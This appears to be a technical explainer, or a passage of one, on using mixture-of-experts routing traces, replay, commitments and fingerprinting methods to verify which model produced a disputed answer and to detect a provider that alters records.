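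A GPU computes each number in a hidden state by adding thousands of products, and how it divides this work among parallel units depends on the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists several places where this happens: the attention kernel splits its sum into a number of parts that depends on the batch, the expert kernel takes its settings from a table indexed by the number of tokens, and the GPUs combine their results with a method that depends on how much data they send. Other people's requests can therefore change the rounding in a user's request, even though the two are mathematically independent. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on SGLang, its answers to 33 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems changed.

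Recomputing a run in a single prefill introduces another difference. When a server prefills 100 tokens and then decodes 50, its attention kernel groups the earlier tokens differently than when it prefills all 150. Reinforcement learning systems have this problem constantly, because they generate text in decode and recompute its probabilities in prefill. Xin and colleagues found that, with standard settings, the recomputed probability matched the original exactly for only 1.0–47.7% of tokens.

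Changing a kernel's settings doesn't always change the results. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 settings of the expert kernel gave exactly the same results as the one in SGLang's deterministic mode. But in another test, two settings of the attention kernel gave different values for 31 of 32 token probabilities. A verifier can't tell from the source code which settings will match, so one who can't copy the provider's settings has to measure the effect.

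When experts have limited capacity, the software may drop some of the tokens routed to them. To work out which ones, a verifier needs the rest of the batch and the rule for filling each expert's places. Better arithmetic can't supply this information. Replaying the trace doesn't help either, because it would send a dropped token to an expert that never processed it.

### How a rounding error replaces an expert

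In a dense model, a tiny error in one hidden state usually causes a tiny error in the next. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can turn a tiny error into a large one. Suppose that at layer 1 of the toy model, the scores of experts 3 and 4 for "cat" are nearly tied, and rounding changes both scores slightly in a second run.

| | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Selected | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
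| Original run | 0.8000 | 0.4003 | 0.4001 | 2, 3 | 0.6665, 0.3335 |
| Second run | 0.8000 | 0.4000 | 0.4002 | 2, 4 | 0.6666, 0.3334 |

The gate weights barely change, but a third of the experts' combined output now comes from expert 4 instead of expert 3. As in the previous section, let the hidden state be $(2,1)$, for which expert 3 outputs $(3,1)$ and expert 4 outputs $(6,4)$. The contribution of the second selected expert then moves from about $(1.00, 0.33)$ to $(2.00, 1.33)$, a change thousands of times larger than the change in the scores.

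If rounding changes each score by at most $\varepsilon$, it can't cause a flip where the router margin is larger than $2\varepsilon$. The number of flips therefore depends on how many margins are $2\varepsilon$ or smaller. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compares small models with 8, 16, 32 and 64 experts and the same total and active sizes. Near-ties made up 2.7% of routing decisions with 8 experts and 23.3% with 64. These counts come from the first 32 steps of training, when the routers had learned very little, so they shouldn't be applied to finished models. The trend is plausible for finished models too, since more experts put more scores close to the cut-off.

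A flip can also cause others, because it changes the hidden state that later routers receive. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) describes tests that forced changes to some expert choices in a Qwen model and a Gemma model. At least one later set of experts changed in 91.5% of the tests on Qwen and 83.5% of those on Gemma. Rounding flips may spread less often, because a forced change can disturb the hidden state more than a swap between two nearly tied experts.

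### How many choices change between two programs

The best measurement of routing flips comes from Ma and colleagues, who were studying why reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models kept collapsing. They used SGLang to generate answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B and saved the router's expert choices for every token, including those in the prompts. They then ran the same tokens through Megatron, a program for training large models, and compared the two sets of choices.

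The two programs differed on about 10% of the routing decisions, where one decision is the set of eight experts selected for one token at one layer. For 94% of tokens, they chose a different set in at least one layer, mostly because each token has 48 layers at which the choice can differ. The average token differed at about six of them. If a typical difference replaces one expert of the eight, nearly 99% of the individual expert identifiers would still match.

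The flips are not spread evenly over the tokens. If each layer had an independent 10% chance of a flip, the share of tokens with no flips at all would be

$$0.9^{48} \approx 0.0064$$

or 0.6%, whereas the observed share was 6%. Differences between layers can't explain the gap. Let $p_\ell$ be the flip rate at layer $\ell$. For a given average rate, the product of the terms $(1-p_\ell)$ is largest when all the rates are equal, so uneven layers would leave even fewer tokens unchanged. An average of six flips in 48 layers is also closer to 12.5% than to 10%, and that rate would leave only 0.2% unchanged. Flips must therefore cluster on certain tokens. Some tokens probably have wide margins at nearly every layer, while on others an early flip sets off more.

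Because flips cluster, the average flip rate is a poor estimate for any one token. During recomputation, a disputed token may go to the original experts at every layer or to different experts at a dozen layers, and the verifier can't tell which without the original trace.

### Replay, step by step

Ma and colleagues dealt with the flips by forcing Megatron to use SGLang's expert choices. They call the method rollout routing replay, a rollout being a response generated for training. A verifier can use the same procedure:

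1. Load the weights from the original run and feed in the recorded tokens, prompt and answer together, in one prefill.
2. At each expert layer, compute the router's scores from the new run's hidden state as usual.
3. Ignore the experts that these scores would select, and take the recorded set $R_{t,\ell}$ from the trace.
4. Recompute the gate weights for the recorded experts from the new scores:
$$g_{i,t} = \frac{s_{i,t}}{\sum_{j \in R_{t,\ell}} s_{j,t}} \quad \text{for } i \in R_{t,\ell}$$
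5. Run those experts, add their outputs in these proportions, and pass the result to the next layer.
6. After the last layer, read off the probability of each recorded token, given the tokens before it.

In the near-tie above, replaying the routing trace restores expert 3, which the recomputation without the trace had replaced with expert 4. The recomputed gate weights are 0.6667 and 0.3333, compared with 0.6665 and 0.3335 in the original run, so an error of a few parts in ten thousand remains in the weights.

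The fourth step suits a trace, which has no gate weights. Ma and colleagues recompute them for a different reason. Training has to adjust the router and can only do so through scores computed in the training run. An investigator isn't training anything, so if the original gate weights survive, it makes sense to force those as well.

During replay, the verifier feeds the model the recorded tokens instead of generating text. If the recorded answer has "sat" after "The cat", the next input is "sat", even if "lay" has a higher recomputed probability. This keeps one small error from changing the rest of the answer. Where the capture software lost rows of the trace, the verifier has to let the router choose the experts, and those choices may flip.

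Archived traces need some care because two methods have similar names. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rollout routing replay from vanilla routing replay, in which the training program saves the expert choices from its own earlier pass over the text. A trace saved for vanilla replay comes from a recomputation, so it isn't a record of the run that produced the answer.

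### How much closer replay gets

Ma and colleagues measured the improvement by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the inference program gives token $v$ the probability $\mu(v)$ and the training program gives it $\pi(v)$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_v \mu(v)\,\log\frac{\mu(v)}{\pi(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Computing it exactly would require the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, so the estimate uses only the roughly 20 million tokens the model wrote. It is the average of $r - 1 - \log r$ over those tokens, where $r = \pi/\mu$ for each token.

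| | KL divergence between the two programs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, routers choose freely | 0.0015 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with replay | 0.00075 |
| Qwen3-8B, a dense model | 0.00064 |

The first figure is equivalent to a difference of about 5.5% in every token's probability, and the second to about 3.9%, but most tokens hardly differ and a few differ a great deal. Replay made large differences about ten times rarer. That matters more to an investigator than the average, because a disputed word may be one of the tokens that differ greatly.

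Replaying the routing trace halved the total divergence and removed nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the mixture-of-experts model and the dense model, Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that routing flips cause most of the extra divergence, although Qwen3-8B is an imperfect control because it is a different network.

Replay can help much more with other weights. In one of their training runs without replay, after 60 steps, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. In the run with replay, the share stayed below 0.01%. The two runs had different weights by then, so the difference isn't purely due to replay's effect on recomputation. But it shows that a verifier who finds small errors in one version of a model can't assume they will be small in the next.

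Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) report in *Relax*, a paper on another training system, that replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% on the same model. This fits the halving of KL divergence reasonably well. For small differences, KL divergence grows with the square of the difference in log-probability, so a 38% cut would reduce it by about 60%. They got the same improvement in a rival system, veRL, but replay added 32% to the time per training step there, compared with 1.9% in their own system. The difference came from how the two systems moved the traces between machines, so a large slowdown points to inefficient software rather than a problem with replay itself.

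### The error that remains

Replaying the routing trace selects the same experts as in the original run, but the rest of the computation still rounds differently. The outputs of attention, the shared experts and the selected experts therefore differ slightly from the original, as do the recomputed gate weights. A dense model has most of these errors too, which is why its divergence isn't zero.

Even the order in which a model adds the experts' outputs can change the text it generates. Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, tested this on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which selects six experts per token. Zhu tried all 720 orders of addition at one layer, keeping the selected experts, their gate weights and their outputs fixed. With one rounding method, the same prompt produced ten different continuations. With another, a Chinese prompt meaning "a friend phoned yesterday" led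 to news of layoffs in 202 of 360 distinct cases and to news of hiring in 113.

Replay at that layer would not have removed the difference, because all the runs used the same experts there. But these results came from rounding methods that the model's own software doesn't use. When Zhu matched the software's rounding, changing the order left every expert choice and word unchanged in all 192 test runs. The study shows that rounding alone can change the story a model writes, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens on real servers.

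Zhu also found that runs can differ internally for several tokens before their text does. The key-value cache carries the small differences forward, and eventually one of them changes which of several closely scored tokens the model picks. So even if the first few tokens of two runs match, a verifier can't conclude that the runs had the same internal state.

Matching the precision of the two programs reduces the remaining error. Zyphra identified the operations in its ZAYA1-8B model that are most sensitive to rounding, including the router's softmax, and ran them at higher precision in both inference and training. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a KL divergence of 0.00013 with this change and replay together, about a sixth of what Ma and colleagues obtained with replay. The models are too different for a fair comparison, since ZAYA1-8B selects only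 one of 16 experts per layer. Still, a verifier who can choose the precision of the recomputation should match the original run's precision before attributing the remaining error to anything else.

Zheng and colleagues point out that replay has a drawback for training, because forcing the recorded experts optimises a slightly different model from the one whose routers choose freely. An investigator wants the recorded choices forced, because the original run made them. But replay will also force a wrong entry without raising an error. If a row has shifted by one position, the model will run experts that suit another token, and the results will merely look worse than usual.

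The verifier can catch many such mistakes by also noting, during replay, which experts the new scores would have selected. Where these differ from the recorded experts, the scores of the two should be close. A recorded expert that scores far below the cut-off suggests a misaligned row, the wrong weights or a missing setting such as a balancing bias. The check works better during replay than in a free run, where one genuine flip can push later routers' scores far from their original values.

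### Making the arithmetic repeatable instead

A provider could avoid most of this by using batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Both vLLM and SGLang offer a mode that uses them. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. Its list of tested mixture-of-experts models includes DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-30B-A3B and both gpt-oss models, but not DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3, though it notes that other models may work. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* gives Qwen3-30B-A3B as an example. SGLang's mode also covers random sampling by using a saved seed.

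The modes are expensive. When SGLang introduced its version, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) put the slowdown at 34%, down from 61.5% for the original kernels from the company Thinking Machines Lab. Later tests by developers of competing methods found larger penalties:

- *LLM-42* (2026) reports that if one request in a batch of 11 needs repeatable output, throughput falls by 56%, because the whole batch has to use the slower kernels.
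- *BlockLock* (2026) finds that vLLM's mode more than doubles latency on two dense Qwen3 models.
- Xin and colleagues measured the time per output token for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four GPUs. It was 1.6 to 6.3 times the normal time in SGLang's mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times in vLLM's, depending on the load.

Newer methods have less overhead. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix only the settings that would otherwise vary with the batch, which brings the time down to 1.04–1.17 times normal. *BlockLock* fixes the shape of the batch, with an overhead of 5.4–6.9%. Fixing the batch's shape may not transfer easily to mixture-of-experts models, because the number of tokens that reach each expert still depends on the other users' text. No one outside the teams that developed these methods seems to have checked either figure.

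If a provider runs this way, and the verifier has the same software, settings and type of GPU, the verifier doesn't need the recorded trace to recompute the run, because it can recompute the trace too. Xin and colleagues reproduced text generated by Qwen3-30B-A3B exactly under different batches, and a training program that used the same kernels matched every recorded token probability to the last bit. An exact match is also easier to interpret than a small divergence, since any discrepancy needs an explanation.

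Replaying a trace is less demanding than using batch-invariant kernels, which guarantee the same result only on the same setup. Replay worked between SGLang and Megatron, whose kernels are quite different. Capturing a trace also reduces throughput by only a few per cent, far less than the deterministic modes do. But a provider has to arrange either one before the run. Since providers often leave batch-invariant kernels off to gain speed, as Zheng and colleagues note, an investigator is more likely to find a trace than an exactly repeatable run.

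### Reruns on the same software and hardware

A verifier will often use the same program and type of GPU as the provider, with only the batch different. No published study seems to have measured how often routing flips happen in this case. The rate is probably below the 10% found between SGLang and Megatron, which differ in their kernels as well as their batches, but that is a guess.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the tests closest to this comparison. They repeated a prompt while changing the other requests in the batch and counted the different completions. Among the dense models, Qwen3-8B always gave the same completion and Qwen3-14B gave two. Among the mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two and gpt-oss-20b gave three or four. The mixture-of-experts models were at least as sensitive as the dense ones, but the prompts and model sizes weren't matched, and the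 tests didn't record expert identifiers. The Qwen3-14B result shows that changing the batch can change the text even in a model without routing.

Someone could easily run the missing experiment by feeding the same tokens through one server under light and heavy loads, saving both traces, counting the flips at each layer, and recording the router margins. If no such figures exist for the model in question, a verifier should measure them before treating any number of flips as suspicious.

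### What can be reconstructed from what survives

The trace is most useful as an addition to the tokens and weights, and it is a poor substitute for either.

| What survives | What a verifier can reconstruct |
|---|---|
| Tokens, weights and trace | Hidden states and token probabilities, using the original experts |
| Tokens and weights | The same, but with some different experts, and an approximate trace |
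| Weights and trace | Much of the text, with a trained decoder, and then a rough replay |
| Trace only | Which experts the router chose at each position, and the text if a decoder for the model already exists |
| Tokens only | The text, but nothing about the computation |

For most questions about a run, recomputing it without the trace is nearly as good as recomputing it with the trace. Based on Ma and colleagues' figures, a verifier without the trace would still get about nine in ten routing decisions right, even with a different program. The trace matters when the answer depends on a close call, such as whether the model would have ranked 40 or 10 as the most likely dose, because a change in one selected expert could reverse the answer.

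A verifier who has the weights but not the tokens can use the weights to train a decoder, and can also test each candidate text by running it through the model and comparing the expert choices with the trace. Errors in the recovered text will still make parts of the replay wrong, because a wrong token changes the hidden states of every token after it.

Zheng and colleagues mention that some reinforcement learning systems update the model while it is still generating a response, so different parts of the response come from different versions of the weights. Replaying the whole response with the final version will produce errors not caused by rounding. To avoid them, a verifier needs to know which version produced each token.

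Even a perfect replay gives only the probability of each token. If the provider sampled at random, the model could have written "40" even if "40" had a probability of 0.3 and "10" had a probability of 0.6. To reproduce that draw, the verifier also needs the random seed and the sampling settings.

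## Whether a verifier can trust a trace supplied by the provider

In the drug dispute, the provider could change 40 mg to 10 mg in its records and save a new trace that matches the altered text. Recomputation can't show when the provider made a trace or whether the model wrote the text. Evidence of either has to be recorded during the original run.

### A checking protocol

A workable check has four steps:

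1. With every answer, the provider computes a commitment to the routing record and sends it to the user.
2. If a dispute arises, the provider hands over the record, and the verifier checks that it matches the commitment.
3. The verifier runs the recorded tokens through a trusted copy of the weights and notes which experts the router selects.
4. The verifier counts the routing decisions that differ from the trace and compares the rate with the rates for honest runs.

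The simplest commitment uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short value, typically 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value, so a provider can't change the data later and still match it. For a long record, the provider can build a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. It hashes each token's row of the trace, then hashes the results together in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. For the three tokens of the toy model, with $\|$ for joining two values end to end, that gives

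$$h_i = H(\text{row}_i), \qquad \text{root} = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\,\|\,h_3\big)$$

If the verifier needs only the row for "cat", the provider sends that row with $h_1$ and $h_3$, and the verifier recomputes the root. For a record of 1,024 tokens, the provider sends ten hashes with the row, or 320 bytes of hashes. The provider should add a random number to each row before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who sees a hash could find the row by hashing likely rows until one matches.

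An outsider has to hold the root, because a provider that keeps the only copy can replace it along with the record. Even then, the provider may have committed to a false trace. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a commitment fixes the data but doesn't certify that anyone computed them correctly.

In the third step, the verifier should first let the trusted router select experts without using the provider's trace. Replaying the trace would keep the hidden states closer to the provider's and so reduce mismatches when the provider is honest, but it would also let a false trace influence the computation meant to check it.

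### How many mismatches are too many

Take an answer of 100 tokens from a model with 48 expert layers, and suppose honest runs differ from the verifier's on 10% of routing decisions, the rate that Ma and colleagues found between two quite different programs. The answer contains 4,800 decisions, so an honest run should produce about 480 mismatches. If the decisions were independent, the standard error of the mismatch rate would be

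$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{4{,}800}} \approx 0.0043$$

or 0.43 percentage points. A trace with 12% mismatches would then lie 4.6 standard errors above the honest average. Chance would produce a result that high about twice in a million honest runs, and the verifier might well accuse the provider of fraud.

The accusation would be premature. Because flips cluster on certain tokens, 48 decisions about one token carry less information than 48 decisions about different tokens. If flips at any two layers for the same token have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error for $n$ tokens, $L$ layers and an honest rate $p$ becomes

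$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nL}\,\big(1 + (L-1)\rho\big)}$$

| Correlation between layers | Equivalent independent decisions | Standard error | Position of a 12% trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,800 | 0.43 points | 4.6 standard errors above average |
| 0.04 | 1,667 | 0.73 points | 2.7 above |
| 0.2 | 462 | 1.40 points | 1.4 above |

If flip rates vary between tokens according to a beta distribution (a standard model for varying rates), a correlation of about 0.04 would account for the 6% of tokens without flips in Ma and colleagues' data. About one honest run in 300 would then look as bad as the suspicious one. With a correlation of 0.2, about one in 13 would.

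Even this correction is too small. Flips also affect later tokens through the key-value cache, so tokens in the same run are correlated. Whole runs may also differ because of their subject, the server load or the type of GPU. If the honest rate varies by two points from run to run, a longer answer can't reduce the uncertainty below two points.

The safest approach is to treat a whole run as one observation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does roughly this for other kinds of evidence, using scores from setups that everyone accepts as honest to set a threshold that few honest batches exceed. For routing traces, the verifier would need several hundred honest runs of similar length and content to find the mismatch rate that only one in a hundred honest runs exceeds.

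### What a comparison of expert choices could catch

No published study seems to have tested routing traces as evidence against a provider that might cheat. The closest work is Karim's paper on integer arithmetic, but Karim says the experiments show only that honest machines agree with each other. A defence against a dishonest server would also need a rule for choosing what to check, a way to fix the intermediate values, and a stated model of the attacker, none of which the paper provides.

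However, the same paper reports that an early version of Karim's program ran OLMoE with the wrong value, 0.000001 instead of 0.00001, for a constant that prevents division by zero when the model rescales its hidden states. On a test of 32 tokens, only 45.5% of its routing decisions matched those of the standard program. With the right constant, 508 of 512 matched. Expert choices can evidently be very sensitive to a wrong setting. But a verifier could make the same mistake, and would then judge more than half of an honest provider's trace to be wrong.

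The mismatch count is almost useless if the provider has edited only a few identifiers in the log, perhaps to remove expert 69 from layer 44, because one changed entry is lost among 480 mismatches that occur without tampering. The verifier may still notice that the trusted router's scores favored expert 69 by a wide margin. If the provider committed to the trace before editing it, the commitment would reveal any such edit, since changing even one identifier changes the root.

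A verifier can usually reject a trace from an unrelated model immediately because its numbers of layers and experts don't match those of the claimed model. A fine-tuned version of the claimed model is harder to recognise. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning leaves a consistent and characteristic pattern in how often a model uses each expert. This suggests that a long trace could reveal the substitution, but usage frequencies alone don't show how many individual routing decisions would change.

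A model's owner can also plant a routing pattern in advance. *PathMark* (2026) describes a watermark in which a secret trigger text makes the router favour experts that the owner picked. In its example, the test succeeds if one of two target experts, out of 60, ranks first in at least 80 of 100 routing decisions. An unmarked router that chose uniformly and independently would pass with a probability of around $10^{-98}$. *PathMark* calls this bound conservative because ordinary text rarely uses the target experts, but 100 decisions about a few tokens are far from independent. The watermark may well work, but its false-alarm rate has to be measured on unmarked models. It also identifies only a model's origin and doesn't show whether a particular run took place.

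Coarser number formats are a more tempting way to cheat, because they save memory and time while leaving most of the text unchanged. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 shifts the hidden states slightly at every layer, so the mismatch rate should rise. But honest changes of arithmetic also cause mismatches. Karim compared the integer version of GLM-4.5-Air with a standard one over the first 16 layers and found that 32 of 480 routing decisions differed, several of them on the same token. Without measured mismatch rates for both honest and coarser versions of a model, a verifier can't tell whether the two ranges overlap.

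A provider could also change the router. Suppose it retrains only the last layer's router, as Yoon and colleagues did to improve their model, and half of that layer's choices change. The mismatch rate over all 48 layers rises only from the expected 10% to about 10.8%, which a verifier would be unlikely to notice. The rate at the last layer, however, rises from 10% to 50%. A verifier should therefore check the mismatch rate for each layer as well as the total.

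Running fewer experts than advertised is harder to detect. The router scores every expert, so a provider that advertises eight per layer could run six and still log the top eight. The missing outputs would alter the hidden states and gradually make later routing choices diverge from the verifier's, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

### Text written elsewhere and passed through the model

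All of these checks assume that the trace comes from the run that produced the text. A provider can get around most of them by having a cheaper model, or a person, write the answer and then running the finished text through the claimed model in a single prefill. The resulting trace is genuine, and any mismatches come only from ordinary rounding.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that a fingerprint of a model's hidden states shows that a forward pass over the text could have produced those states, but not that the model's sampling procedure produced the text. They call the first property "reconstructability" and the second "generation authenticity". Their argument applies equally to routing traces, because the same forward pass determines the expert choices.

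The trick could still save a provider money, although they argue that it makes little economic sense because the provider has to run the expensive model anyway. They report that prefill often processes tokens three to five times as fast as decode, so passing finished text through the model might cost a fifth to a third as much as generating it. A provider that wants to hide one embarrassing answer won't care about the cost.

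A commitment can reveal only tampering that happens after the provider sends it. If the user received a root along with the answer of 40 mg, the provider can't later produce a matching record for 10 mg. But if someone other than the model wrote the answer before the provider computed the root, the record will still match the root.

### Checking the words against a shared random seed

To test whether a model wrote a text, a verifier can check the random choices that went into it. Many inference programs, including vLLM, pick a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total. With $\ell_i$ for the logit of token $i$, $T$ for the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice is) and $g_i$ for noise computed from a seed, the total is

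$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Anyone with the seed can regenerate the noise. The verifier runs the finished text through the model in one prefill, adds the same noise at each position, and finds the token $\hat t$ that should have won. Karvonen and colleagues' test, Token-DiFR, scores the provider's token $t^*$ by how far it falls short:

$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}$$

The score is zero when the two tokens agree. Suppose the model gave "10" a probability of 0.6 and "40" a probability of 0.3, the temperature was 1, and the seed produced noise of 0.20 for "10" and 1.50 for "40". Using the logarithms of the probabilities as logits, the totals are −0.31 and 0.30, so the model should have written "40". If the provider recorded "10", its score is 0.61.

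How suspicious such a score is depends on the model and the hardware. For Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, fewer than one token in a thousand scored that high in honest runs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, about one token in a hundred did when an honest provider used A100 GPUs and the verifier used the newer H200. With that setup, an unaltered answer of a few hundred tokens would contain several such tokens.

Honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B vary more than those of the dense Qwen3-8B, as measured by the share of tokens that match exactly. The verifier used vLLM on one H200 throughout.

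| Provider's setup | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: same as the verifier's | 99.9% | 99% |
| Honest: four H200s | 98% | 99% |
| Honest: one A100 | 97% | 99% |
| Honest: Hugging Face software | 95% | 99% |
| 8-bit weights | 97% | 97% |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 96% | 97% |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 92% |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 79% |

For Qwen3-8B, every honest setup matched more often than every altered one. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest provider with different software matched less often than one that had secretly switched to an 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the mixture-of-experts design or the current software was responsible. Routing flips are a plausible cause, since Ma and colleagues found many of them in the same model. Either way, a verifier who judges a routing trace from this model without matching the provider's setup could mistake an honest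 provider for a dishonest one.

Averaging scores over many tokens makes the test much stronger. This table gives the AUC of this test and a second one, the activation fingerprint, for separating altered runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B from a pool of honest vLLM runs on both types of GPU.

| Test | Tokens | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared seed | 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
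| Shared seed | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| Shared seed | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |
| Activation fingerprint | 2 | 1.000 | 0.951 | 0.862 |
| Activation fingerprint | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.876 |

The shared-seed test works well for a customer who wants to know whether a provider systematically uses a cheaper version of a model. It works less well for a dispute about one answer, because the answer may contain only a hundred tokens and a single altered word barely changes the average score. If the hardware and software match, the investigator can check the disputed word's own score instead, because honest runs then agree on all but about one token in a thousand.

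Someone other than the provider should choose the seed, because a provider that can pick it afterwards could try many seeds until one favoured a short false answer. The test at temperature zero needs no seed, because the model takes the most likely token. However, Karvonen and colleagues note that a provider could recognise such requests and behave well only for them.

They also tried temperature zero on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two scored within the range expected from the number formats they advertised. The other three diverged more, and at least two of them used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that the provider and the verifier ran different things, but it doesn't identify the difference.

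### Smaller fingerprints than a trace

The activation fingerprint in the table compares hidden states directly. The provider multiplies a token's hidden state by a random matrix that both sides know and sends the result, which reduces thousands of numbers to a handful. The verifier does the same with its own hidden state and measures the distance between the two results. A coarser number format shifts these numbers even when the token stays the same, so a few tokens are enough to detect it.

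The fingerprint's AUC of about 0.87 for detecting a changed temperature is misleading. Temperature only affects the choice of a token after the forward pass, so a fingerprint of the forward pass can't measure it. The honest pool mixed different GPU setups, whereas the altered runs all used a single H200, so the classifier probably recognised the hardware. Karvonen and colleagues warn of this effect. When they allowed only 1% false alarms, the fingerprint did hardly better than chance.

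TOPLOC, an earlier method (2025), records the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the last hidden state and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. The verifier reruns the text and compares its own values with the recorded ones. The original version used one fixed threshold for all models, and Karvonen and colleagues say this misses small changes such as a coarser number format. When they trained a separate classifier on TOPLOC's measurements, it detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens, so the threshold seems to have been the main problem.

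These methods need far less data than a routing trace. The fingerprint figures are the smallest amounts of data that were enough to detect an 8-bit cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of at least 0.999, counting only thresholds with a false alarm rate under 1%.

| Method | What the provider saves | Bytes per token, same GPU type | Bytes per token, different GPU type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing trace | 384 expert identifiers | 384 | 384 |
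| Shared seed | The seed, once per request | About 0 | About 0 |
| Activation fingerprint | Compressed hidden state, for some tokens | 0.28 | 7.25 |
| TOPLOC | Largest values in the last hidden state, for some tokens | 0.56 | 32 |

A trace is larger than a fingerprint but can miss changes that the fingerprint detects. If the router margins are wide, a hidden state can shift considerably without changing any expert choice, so the fingerprint changes while the trace stays the same. A provider that only wants to prove it runs the advertised model would do better to save a fingerprint and agree on seeds. Saving the larger trace makes sense if an investigator also wants to replay the run or recover lost text, because a fingerprint of a few bytes can't support either.

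### Auditing committed values without a full rerun

Baser and colleagues designed TensorCommitments for a verifier who lacks the resources to rerun the model. The provider commits to the hidden states at every layer, then the verifier requests a few of them and checks the arithmetic that produced them. The scheme can commit to any array of numbers, including expert identifiers.

Instead of hashing the numbers, the provider finds a polynomial $f$ that passes through them. In the simplest version, with one variable, it publishes

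$$C = g^{f(\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a secret number that nobody should know and $g$ belongs to a group in which recovering exponents is infeasible. The provider can compute $C$ from public powers of $g$ without learning $\tau$. To prove that the entry at position $\omega$ is $y$, it uses the fact that $f(\omega) = y$ exactly when $X - \omega$ divides $f(X) - y$:

$$f(X) - y = q(X)\,(X - \omega)$$

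The provider sends a commitment to $q$, and the verifier checks the equation at $\tau$ without knowing $\tau$. TensorCommitments uses several variables, one for each dimension of the array, which makes the polynomial faster to compute. It then arranges the commitments in a tree, so one root can cover a whole conversation.

For a LLaMA2-13B inference that took about 10.2 seconds, the method added 98.6 milliseconds of work for the provider and 12 milliseconds for the verifier. In its developers' own tests, it detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. Some of these attacks were designed to leave the last layer's largest values almost unchanged, and TOPLOC checks only those values.

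The guarantee is statistical because the verifier checks only a sample. If it checks layer $\ell$ with probability $p_\ell$, a fraction $\rho_\ell$ of that layer's entries is wrong by more than a set tolerance, and it samples $k$ entries, the probability that it accepts a false record is at most about

$$1 - p_\ell\big[1 - (1-\rho_\ell)^k\big]$$

If the verifier has a 50% chance of checking a layer, 1% of that layer's entries are wrong, and the verifier samples 100 of them, it could still accept the record 68% of the time. More samples can't bring this below 50%, because half the time the verifier never checks that layer. The verifier also has to choose layers unpredictably, or the provider can confine its cheating to layers that won't be checked. Anyone who retained the secret $\tau$ from the setup could also open a commitment to false values.

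Storage is also a problem for forensics. A dispute may begin months after the run, and the provider needs the exact numbers it committed to in order to answer the verifier's questions, because a rerun might round differently and no longer match. Baser and colleagues put these numbers at 33.1 MiB per token for LLaMA2-13B, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 32 GiB. A routing trace for an answer of the same length from Qwen3-30B-A3B takes 384 kilobytes, which a provider could easily keep.

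Baser and colleagues state that their commitment checks don't establish provenance. If a provider passes someone else's text through the right model and commits to the result, the arithmetic is correct and the audit finds no error.

### When the weights are secret

Only the provider can rerun a closed model, so outsiders can't test a trace that the provider publishes for it. They also can't measure how often traces mismatch when the provider is honest.

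In principle, a zero-knowledge proof would let a verifier trust the trace, because it proves that a computation is correct without revealing the weights. Such proofs are still too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 986 seconds to commit and 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass of LLaMA-2-13B. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

A more practical option is to give a third-party reviewer access to the weights under a confidentiality agreement. The provider would publish a hash of the weights when it deploys a model, so the reviewer could later confirm that it received the same ones. The reviewer should choose which requests to check and rerun them on hardware the provider doesn't control. This makes the rerun independent, but it doesn't show what happened before the reviewer arrived, so the commitments still have to date from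 the original runs.

Confidential review also limits what the traces reveal. Routing can expose how a model was fine-tuned, as well as much of the text. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* describes an attacker who observes a model's routing and output logits while it generates text freely, and uses them to closely approximate the pattern of expert use on the private fine-tuning data. A provider therefore has a legitimate reason not to publish its traces, although a dishonest provider could give the same reason.

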